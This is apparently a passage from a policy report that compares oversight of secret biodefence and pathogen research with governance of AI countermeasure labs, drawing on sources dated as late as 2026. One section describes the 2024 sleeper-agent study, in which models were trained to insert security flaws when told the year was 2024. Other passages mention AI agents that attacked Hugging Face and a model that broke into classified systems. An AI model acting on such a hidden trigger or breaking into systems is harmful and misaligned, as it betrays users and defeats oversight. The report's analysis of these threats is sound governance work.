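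The United States ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. It produced a stockpile of weapons but few medical defences. Work at Fort Detrick, the army's laboratory in Maryland, then became mostly unclassified medical research. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, then built a much larger secret programme. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, moved to the United States in 1992 and said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The unclassified research at Fort Detrick hadn't reassured him, because he couldn't learn from it what other laboratories might be doing.

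### What the biological weapons treaty permits

The 1972 treaty now has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office. Article I, which NTI reproduces, contains two bans:

- Members may not make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.
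- They may not make, acquire or keep weapons or means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war.

The Biological Weapons Convention allows a country to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to put in a missile. It sets no numerical limit on quantity, so whether a stock is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States accepted a treaty without them because it had already decided that biological weapons had little military use. Inspection would also have been difficult, because a factory can use the same tanks for vaccines and weapons, and a government that destroys its stock before a visit can regrow it from one vial. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five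 permanent members can block an investigation.

Since 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations, which now cover their biodefence programmes. These declarations have no legal force, and many members don't submit them. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and business secrets without catching countries that cheated.

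### Why the chemical treaty is stricter

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows protective work, but each member must send information on its protective programme every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004) gives greater transparency as the reason for this requirement.

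The treaty also limits a country's holdings of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, to one tonne for all permitted purposes combined. The country may make them at a single small-scale facility. The treaty text from India's NACWC requires it to declare that facility and open it to inspection. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, which is enough to test gas masks but far too little to fight a war.

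Many governments have neglected their duty to report on protective programmes. By June 2018, 35 of the OPCW's 193 members had sent it no such information in 21 years (OPCW, 2018). Inspectors also cannot find what a government hides well. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but the following March someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia.

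Even so, when a government declares its protective work, others can check the declaration. If inspectors then find undeclared nerve agent, the government can't easily pass it off as part of its defence programme.

### Bacchus, Clear Vision and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, summarised what they involved:

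| Project | Agency | What it involved | What officials wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small plant, built from equipment anyone could buy, that made a harmless stand-in for anthrax | Could terrorists build such a plant without attracting attention? |
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Building and testing a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet | How well would the bomblet work? |
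| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines | Would the American vaccine protect soldiers? |

These were reasonable questions for a defender. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that the CIA feared the Soviet bomblet was for sale and built its own only after failing to buy one.

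The bomblet caused the most serious legal dispute. Critics pointed out that the ban on means of delivery, unlike the ban on agents, contains no exception for protective purposes. Supporters replied that the copy had no fuse and that the CIA had designed it for measurement, not for "hostile purposes", an explanation American officials would hardly have accepted from Iraq. Some officials in the Clinton administration had doubted that the tests were legal, but Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke insisted that all the work was "consistent with U.S. treaty obligations" (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). No international body ever ruled on the question.

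The United States had also left Clear Vision out of its annual declarations, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*. The news came six weeks after Washington rejected the protocol, so it was easy to suspect that the government had been protecting its secret projects. Clarke denied this, but she told reporters that the protocol would have made biodefence "very hard".

It's hard to say how much the secrecy damaged trust. Allies privately told the Acronym Institute that they would have complained openly if the attacks of 11 September hadn't happened a week later, so their silence doesn't show that they accepted the projects. The United States could probably have avoided much of the suspicion by declaring that the projects existed and keeping the results classified, since only the results could have helped an attacker.

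### The anthrax letters

Within weeks the United States suffered a real biological attack. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill.

The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI closed the case in 2010. It had earlier pursued another former Fort Detrick scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

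Researchers found four unusual genetic changes in the anthrax bacteria from the letters, then looked for them in samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Of 947 samples that gave clear results, eight had all four changes. The FBI traced all eight to a flask that Ivins kept.

In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that this evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but couldn't prove it. The same changes might have arisen separately in another culture, and someone would have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents before filling the letters. The committee wasn't asked to judge whether Ivins was guilty. Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, and well over 100 people had access to it or to samples from it. The rest of the FBI's case was circumstantial and included the unusual hours Ivins spent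 alone in the laboratory at night.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the attacker had passed the government's checks and worked on defences against anthrax. Keeping research secret from outsiders does not prevent attacks by insiders. Ivins also helped the FBI analyse the spores from one of the letters, because few people had the necessary expertise. After the attacks the government greatly expanded biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens.

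### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with American government funding finished studies of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. The virus rarely spread from person to person, but Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin found that changes to it could let it spread through the air between mammals.

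The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, read the papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Like the cryptographers' voluntary review, the recommendation had no legal force. The following month, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

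The board wanted flu scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers. Nobody found a workable way to arrange this, for several reasons:

- US export controls exempt research that scientists intend to publish. Once the details were secret, the exemption might no longer apply, and sending them to a foreign scientist could require a licence.
- Under freedom of information law, anyone can request documents that a federal agency holds. Classification would have given firm protection, but would have shut out most foreign scientists. It also made little sense for a paper written in Rotterdam.
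- Somebody had to choose the recipients. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks, such as Indonesia and Egypt, needed the information most and had reason to resent an American list of trusted scientists.

In March 2012 the board read revised versions and changed its mind. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that the Rotterdam virus was less deadly than many had feared, and members also valued the papers' usefulness for spotting dangerous changes in wild viruses. There was no way to share the details selectively, which strengthened the case for publishing everything. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

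No attacker is known to have used the papers, but that is weak evidence about the risk, because very few people could have repeated the work. The benefits are also disputed. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that such research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread. That finding supports doing some of the experiments, but not necessarily publishing every method.

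By the time the board considered the papers, the teams had done the work and many colleagues had heard about it. Microsoft's researchers had more success with tiered access to their redesigned proteins in 2025. They started planning for confidentiality early, and freedom of information requests don't apply to a private company's own files.

### US policy from 1985 to 2026

President Reagan set the basic rule for American science in a 1985 directive. Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. It can't restrict unclassified fundamental research that it funds unless a statute allows this, so officials who worry about an unclassified paper can do little except try persuasion.

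From 2012 the government concentrated on reviewing experiments before and during the work:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March 2012 | Federal agencies start reviewing seven kinds of risky experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
| September 2014 | The government publishes rules for universities to carry out similar reviews |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
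| 2017 | The health department starts reviewing proposals that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, and the pause ends |
| May 2024 | A new policy combines and widens these rules, starting on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 120 days |
| July 2026 | The government publishes the replacement |

Wolinetz (2024), a former official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate that each of the earlier rules responded to the threat of its day, but that officials had spent years preparing them. The 2025 order stopped the latest policy one day before it was due to start. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its own deadline. The replacement policy is dated more than ten months after that deadline.

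The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that is substantially likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist a vaccine, and that could seriously harm society. Work that might fall into this category goes to an outside board, which should decide within 90 days, though projects that are urgent in an emergency or "critical to national security" can get a decision in 30. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

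*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. A list misses new pathogens until someone adds them, so Wain-Hobson, a supporter of tighter control, welcomes the reduced reliance on lists in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But scientists can't easily tell what the new rules forbid. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, fears the policy could prove too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

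Project Jefferson would be a hard case under this policy. It aimed to recreate a strain that might resist a vaccine, and vaccine resistance is one of the policy's banned outcomes. But the project was also meant to improve a medical countermeasure, which the policy explicitly does not prohibit. A footnote tells officials to weigh a countermeasure's benefits against the possible harm, although the main text bans dangerous work outright.

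The policy may also conflict with the 1985 directive, because it can require researchers to accept limits on sharing information as a condition of funding, even when their work is unclassified. It does not mention the directive, so it isn't clear which would prevail if a scientist wanted to publish and the agency objected. The policy mostly exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design a new pathogen, until someone proposes to make the pathogen, although the design could be useful to an attacker long before then.

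By late November 2026 little had changed in laboratories. The policy gives two different deadlines for agencies to issue detailed guidance, 120 days and 180 days, so the guidance was due either on 17 November or in mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until NIH's own guidance is ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, listed no such guidance on 24 November.

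### Making dangerous AI to test defences

AI researchers also create threats on purpose, as they did with the Toronto worm. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A rival government that discovered such work in a secret laboratory might reasonably suspect a weapons programme.

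Researchers can reduce both the danger and the suspicion by building no more of the threat than the test requires. Harmless bacteria were enough for the Bacchus test, and the Toronto team left out features that would have helped its worm hide. Researchers can also decide before they begin what they will publish and who may see the rest. Once the bird flu experiments were done, there was no good way to restrict the details.

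Governments could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's example by declaring which laboratories build hostile AI for tests, while keeping the models and methods secret. Quantity limits would work less well, because models are easy to copy. Inspectors could examine a laboratory's containment and count its chips, but they couldn't confirm that no copy of a model had left.

The anthrax case suggests that no one working alone should be able to remove a dangerous model from a laboratory. It also suggests that a laboratory shouldn't be the only investigator of its own leak, even if its staff understand the model best.

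A rule that restricts research based on bad outcomes could block as much useful work in AI as in biology. If a funder banned any research that makes a model more deceptive, it would stop the 2024 experiment along with reckless ones. A fast track for national security would be too lenient, because the most secret projects would get the shortest review.

The comparison with pathogens is also weaker because an escaped test model may be easier to stop than an escaped virus. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers, but an open-weight model running elsewhere would be harder to stop.

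The flu researchers also created a danger that might never have arisen naturally. AI companies build highly capable models to sell, so a test that provokes dangerous behaviour often reveals a risk that customers would soon face anyway. The case for allowing such tests is therefore stronger than it was for the flu experiments. But researchers who train a model to be harmful have to justify their work as the flu researchers had to.

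The American government controls pathogen research mainly by deciding what to fund. Its grant conditions, like those on DNA screening, don't apply to privately funded work, which includes most work on the most capable AI models. A rule requiring AI companies to stop a dangerous test and report it within 24 hours would therefore have to be set by law or contract.

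## Who would run the research and who would oversee it

In his 2023 essay, Bengio proposed leaving countermeasure research to a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, rather than to governments or companies. The laboratories would build safe defensive AI and share their results with one another but not with the public. Nobody has set up this network. LawZero comes closest, but it is a single laboratory that started with philanthropic money. Governments and companies have created other bodies, but most of these test AI models, collect incident reports or prosecute crimes.

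### What each part of the network is for

| Feature | Failure it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several laboratories | One creates a rogue AI and nobody else has AI strong enough to resist it | Thieves have more places to steal from |
| Different democracies | One country's democracy collapses while it controls the most capable AI | Excluded countries may see a hostile alliance |
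| Nonprofit status | Investors push for market share at the expense of safety | The laboratories raise money more slowly |
| Independence from governments | A government uses the AI against rivals or its own opponents | The laboratories still need public money, secrets and clearances |
| Sharing inside the network | One laboratory gets far ahead of the others | A shared method can spread the same flaw to every laboratory |
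| A ban on seeking military or economic dominance | The network starts an arms race | Outsiders can't easily check compliance |
| A common body | Laboratories follow different safety standards | The body could itself become too powerful |

Bengio doesn't trust companies with this research, because their investors expect rising revenue. For example, an AI system that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses, so a company has reason to build the riskier kind. A company also has reason to hide its best discoveries from competitors.

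Laboratories in the network would compete a little while building on one another's results. Bengio points out that just a few laboratories made the early advances in deep learning. But they published their work and outsiders could improve on it, so the example supports open science at least as well as it supports a closed network.

### Can the laboratories be independent of the governments that fund them?

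Bengio recognises that governments may attach conditions to their money. He wants democracies to negotiate the funding together so that they can rule out using the laboratories for dominance. This would work best if no single country paid too large a share. A government that paid 60% of the budget could probably close the network by leaving, whereas the network would lose only 20% if one of five equal contributors left.

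Secrets and clearances are harder to pool. Intelligence agencies usually share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. A Canadian laboratory that received an American secret might therefore have to ask the US government before telling its French partner. Any government could also withdraw a researcher's clearance, even if the laboratory's constitution made it independent.

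Access to AI models creates the same dependence. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced Anthropic to disable both. A Montreal laboratory that built its defences on an American model could lose them just as suddenly.

By 2024 Bengio was suggesting CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio called for organisations that governments fund but keep at arm's length. CERN is a good precedent for the funding, because its member states have paid for an expensive laboratory together for decades. However, those states also control its council and budget, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires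 it to make its results available. CERN is not a good precedent for the secrecy, since Bengio's network would keep many of its results secret and work closely with national security agencies.

The conflict would be smaller if the network did no classified research. The laboratories could do confidential work under contracts, while each government kept its own classified unit to combine the results with intelligence. Governments could pass useful extracts back to them, as the US nuclear agency did for Anthropic's classifier. The laboratories would be more independent but know less about the attackers they were preparing for.

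### Would the network start an arms race?

Bengio wants the network's AI systems to surpass any rogue AI that someone could build from published research. A government outside the network could see a group of democracies secretly building such systems as an attempt to dominate everyone else. The rule against seeking dominance might not reassure it, because many defensive tools can also be used to attack. Members of the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections, discovered that a rule based on purpose is hard to verify.

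Bengio replies that the network would share some safety methods with every country, that a link to the United Nations would give poorer countries a say, and that the network would pass on discoveries useful in medicine or climate policy. In his 2024 paper, he argues that everyone benefits if every country knows how to evaluate risks and add safeguards, but that sharing advances in capability would increase all the risks. He acknowledges that the two kinds of research overlap, because a better safeguard has to predict harm better, which takes a more capable model. The network would therefore sometimes have to withhold the findings that excluded countries most wanted.

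Supporters could also reply that companies and governments are racing already, so a few more laboratories would make little difference. This is plausible while the laboratories are small, but rivals would have reason to respond if the laboratories trained models as large as the leading companies'. Bengio wants research on ways to verify AI treaties, such as hardware that can show how its owner is using it, but leading chips don't yet have suitable security modules. Until they do, the network could invite foreign observers to watch its safety tests, though observers couldn't rule out a second, hidden project.

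### Do several laboratories make theft more likely?

Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance each year of losing its most dangerous model to a thief, and the risks are independent:

- One laboratory over ten years: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- Five laboratories over ten years: 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The result is very different for political takeover. If each host government independently had a 2% chance of seizing its laboratory in a given year, the chance that all five did so that year would be 0.02^5, or about three in a billion. A network makes it more likely that at least one laboratory fails, but much less likely that nobody trustworthy has a defence.

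The trade is bad if a single stolen copy could cause a catastrophe. The network could reduce the risk by storing its most dangerous models in only two countries and giving the other laboratories limited remote access. Even classified systems may not be safe enough. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

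### A national programme or a company-led one

A national programme could start sooner, because it would need only one budget and one system of clearances. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* describes two possible American models. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and a year later President Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, to the original Manhattan Project. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to the commission that "an AGI race is a suicide race". A national programme that built only defences would be less provocative, but it would still depend on one government to keep using them well.

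Companies already have the most capable models, the staff and the chips. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations in a few months, faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, share information about threats and weaknesses in AI models under an agreement. They also helped create a research fund of more than $10 million.

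Companies can change their minds about safety work. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether its models had become too dangerous. OpenAI had recently said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of them. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere. Even so, no outside body had to approve the decision. Company-led sharing suits fast work such as software repair, but countries need a more durable arrangement for defences they expect to rely on for years.

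### Deterrence and riding it out

Some strategies depend less on new laboratories. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which openly tries to monopolise superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotaging it. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and might eventually strike data centres. If every leading state expects this, each has a reason not to seek a monopoly.

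Deterrence works only against someone who has something to lose and whom others can identify. A criminal with a downloaded model may have no data centre to threaten, and a rogue AI on stolen computers has no government to answer for it. Rivals also have to judge correctly when a project has become dangerous, because they could start a war over a harmless one or act too late to stop a dangerous one. Bengio's laboratories might become targets too, although a rival might hesitate to attack several countries at once.

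In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from a similar worry about racing but rely mainly on resilience. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, since a state that expects to survive an opponent's sudden advance has less reason to attack first.

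Resilience works no matter who turns out to be ahead, and much of it needs no agreement with rivals. Backups and manual controls also help against rogue AI. But countering an adversary's military AI may require secret weapons research, which could alarm the adversary as much as Bengio's laboratories would. Resilience is therefore the safer starting point, and a network could later add the defences that no country can build alone.

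### What existed by early December 2026

| Body | Job | Research money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US centre for testing AI (CAISSI) | Evaluates models and develops standards | $10 million or $15 million a year for all its work, depending on the source |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and funds research | Budget of roughly $80–90 million a year |
| International network of AI institutes | Compares test methods and tests models jointly | Members fund their own work |
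| Frontier Model Forum | Shares information between AI companies | A fund of more than $10 million |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates US policy and reports to the president | None announced |
| Justice Department task force | Protects American AI from hostile states and criminals | None announced |
| US–China incident channel | Lets each government warn the other | Not a research body |

The US and UK institutes also fund work unrelated to countermeasures, so they spend less on countermeasures than the figures in the table. CERN costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

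The American centre used to have a clearer place among the security agencies. In November 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments to test AI models for national security risks. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

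*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its director lost the job within days of starting in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others hope the arrangement will bring more money.

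In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

On paper, the international network looks most like Bengio's design, but it connects government bodies that mainly test AI and has no joint laboratory for building defences. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. China isn't a member.

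### Two new American task forces

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force won't be a research laboratory.

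The Force's charter covers threats to energy, transport, water and biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times. The Force will also consider whether AI companies must tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has made incident reporting a priority. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites (MeriTalk, 2026).

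The Force also has to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A body with both jobs may play down a danger if dealing with it would slow American companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force will look for ways to use existing powers to improve incident response. That could help quickly, but it wouldn't create new legal duties.

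The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force will protect American AI technology from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecution may deter AI-equipped attackers, but it won't stop a rogue AI or produce a new defence.

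### The proposal for a last-resort defence

Rob Wasinger, a former Trump transition official, and Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident, want the Super Intelligence Force to plan for the worst case. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, an opinion article for The Hill that Yang republished on 3 December, propose a system with three parts:

- Early warning: compulsory incident reports, independent monitoring, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers.
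- Emergency shutdown: legal power to stop dangerous computing, including backup generators and the chips themselves.
- International isolation: a firewall that cuts dangerous foreign AI off from American networks.

A shutdown would be allowed only to counter an independently verified, imminent threat to human existence, and only when no safer option remained. An independent body would authorise it quickly, courts and Congress would then review it, and the order would expire automatically.

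Writing these rules before a crisis is sensible, but the threshold is very high. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below it, and by the time officials could verify a threat to everyone's existence, the AI might have spread too far to stop. The proposal needs lower thresholds for lesser measures, such as pausing one data centre. It also relies on chips that governments can disable remotely, which manufacturers haven't built. A firewall wouldn't remove copies already inside the country.

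Wasinger and Yang accept that the Force can't build the system in 120 days. They want it to settle the design, propose laws and start technical work. Others want it to put more weight on competition. Frances Townsend, who was George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, wrote an article in RealClearPolitics headlined *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

### The US–China incident channel

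After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington and Beijing both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their wording, which is almost the same except that the American version uses the term "super intelligence". Neither announcement explained what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one.

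*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires American AI companies to report incidents to their own government, so Washington may have nothing to pass on. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides them among several agencies, some of which lack the expertise to judge an advanced model.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this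 agreement.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages would help, and so would an agreement that reporting an accident isn't an admission of guilt.

### How to oversee secret research

Journalists and academic reviewers can't catch mistakes in work they aren't allowed to see. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* complains that major military AI contracts from 2025 and 2026 remain secret, so the public can't tell what the government is building. A countermeasure programme could publish its budget, its overall purpose and the law it works under without helping an attacker. It would need other safeguards for the work it keeps secret.

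Outside reviewers with security clearances could test whether a secret defence works and whether it is really a weapon. In the United States, JASON, a group made up mostly of academic scientists, has advised the government on classified subjects since 1960. But reviewers need protection from the people they review. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counterterrorism programmes, and left it too small to make formal decisions. Fixed terms, a separate budget and a right to publish an unclassified dissent would make such interference harder.

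Legislators, unlike reviewers, can cut off a programme's money. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees informed, though a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. The committees depend on what the agencies show them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to study the agency. A committee overseeing AI would need its own technical staff and secure copies of the records.

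Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised more oversight of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority. If oversight stays divided, each committee might see only part of a secret programme. A multinational network would have this problem on a larger scale, because no parliament could demand another country's files. Its members could agree at the start to let a joint group of cleared legislators see everything the laboratories produce.

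Secrecy should also end by default. Because defences against AI go out of date quickly, each secret could expire after 12 months unless outside reviewers renew it for a stated reason. If they renewed half of the remaining secrets each year, about 3% would still be secret after five years. Information about spies or dangerous pathogens would need longer protection.

Finally, the programme needs rules for sharing safety findings with rivals, written before anyone has a particular secret to protect. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. A similar rule could require an immediate warning about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, even if the warning embarrassed the government that sent it.

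The programme could hold methods for testing or containing AI for a short review, perhaps 90 days, then share them unless reviewers found that they would mainly help an attacker. It would normally keep alarm thresholds and advances in capability secret. The people who decide should include someone who is not responsible for keeping the country ahead, because an official with that responsibility will find a reason to keep almost anything from a rival.
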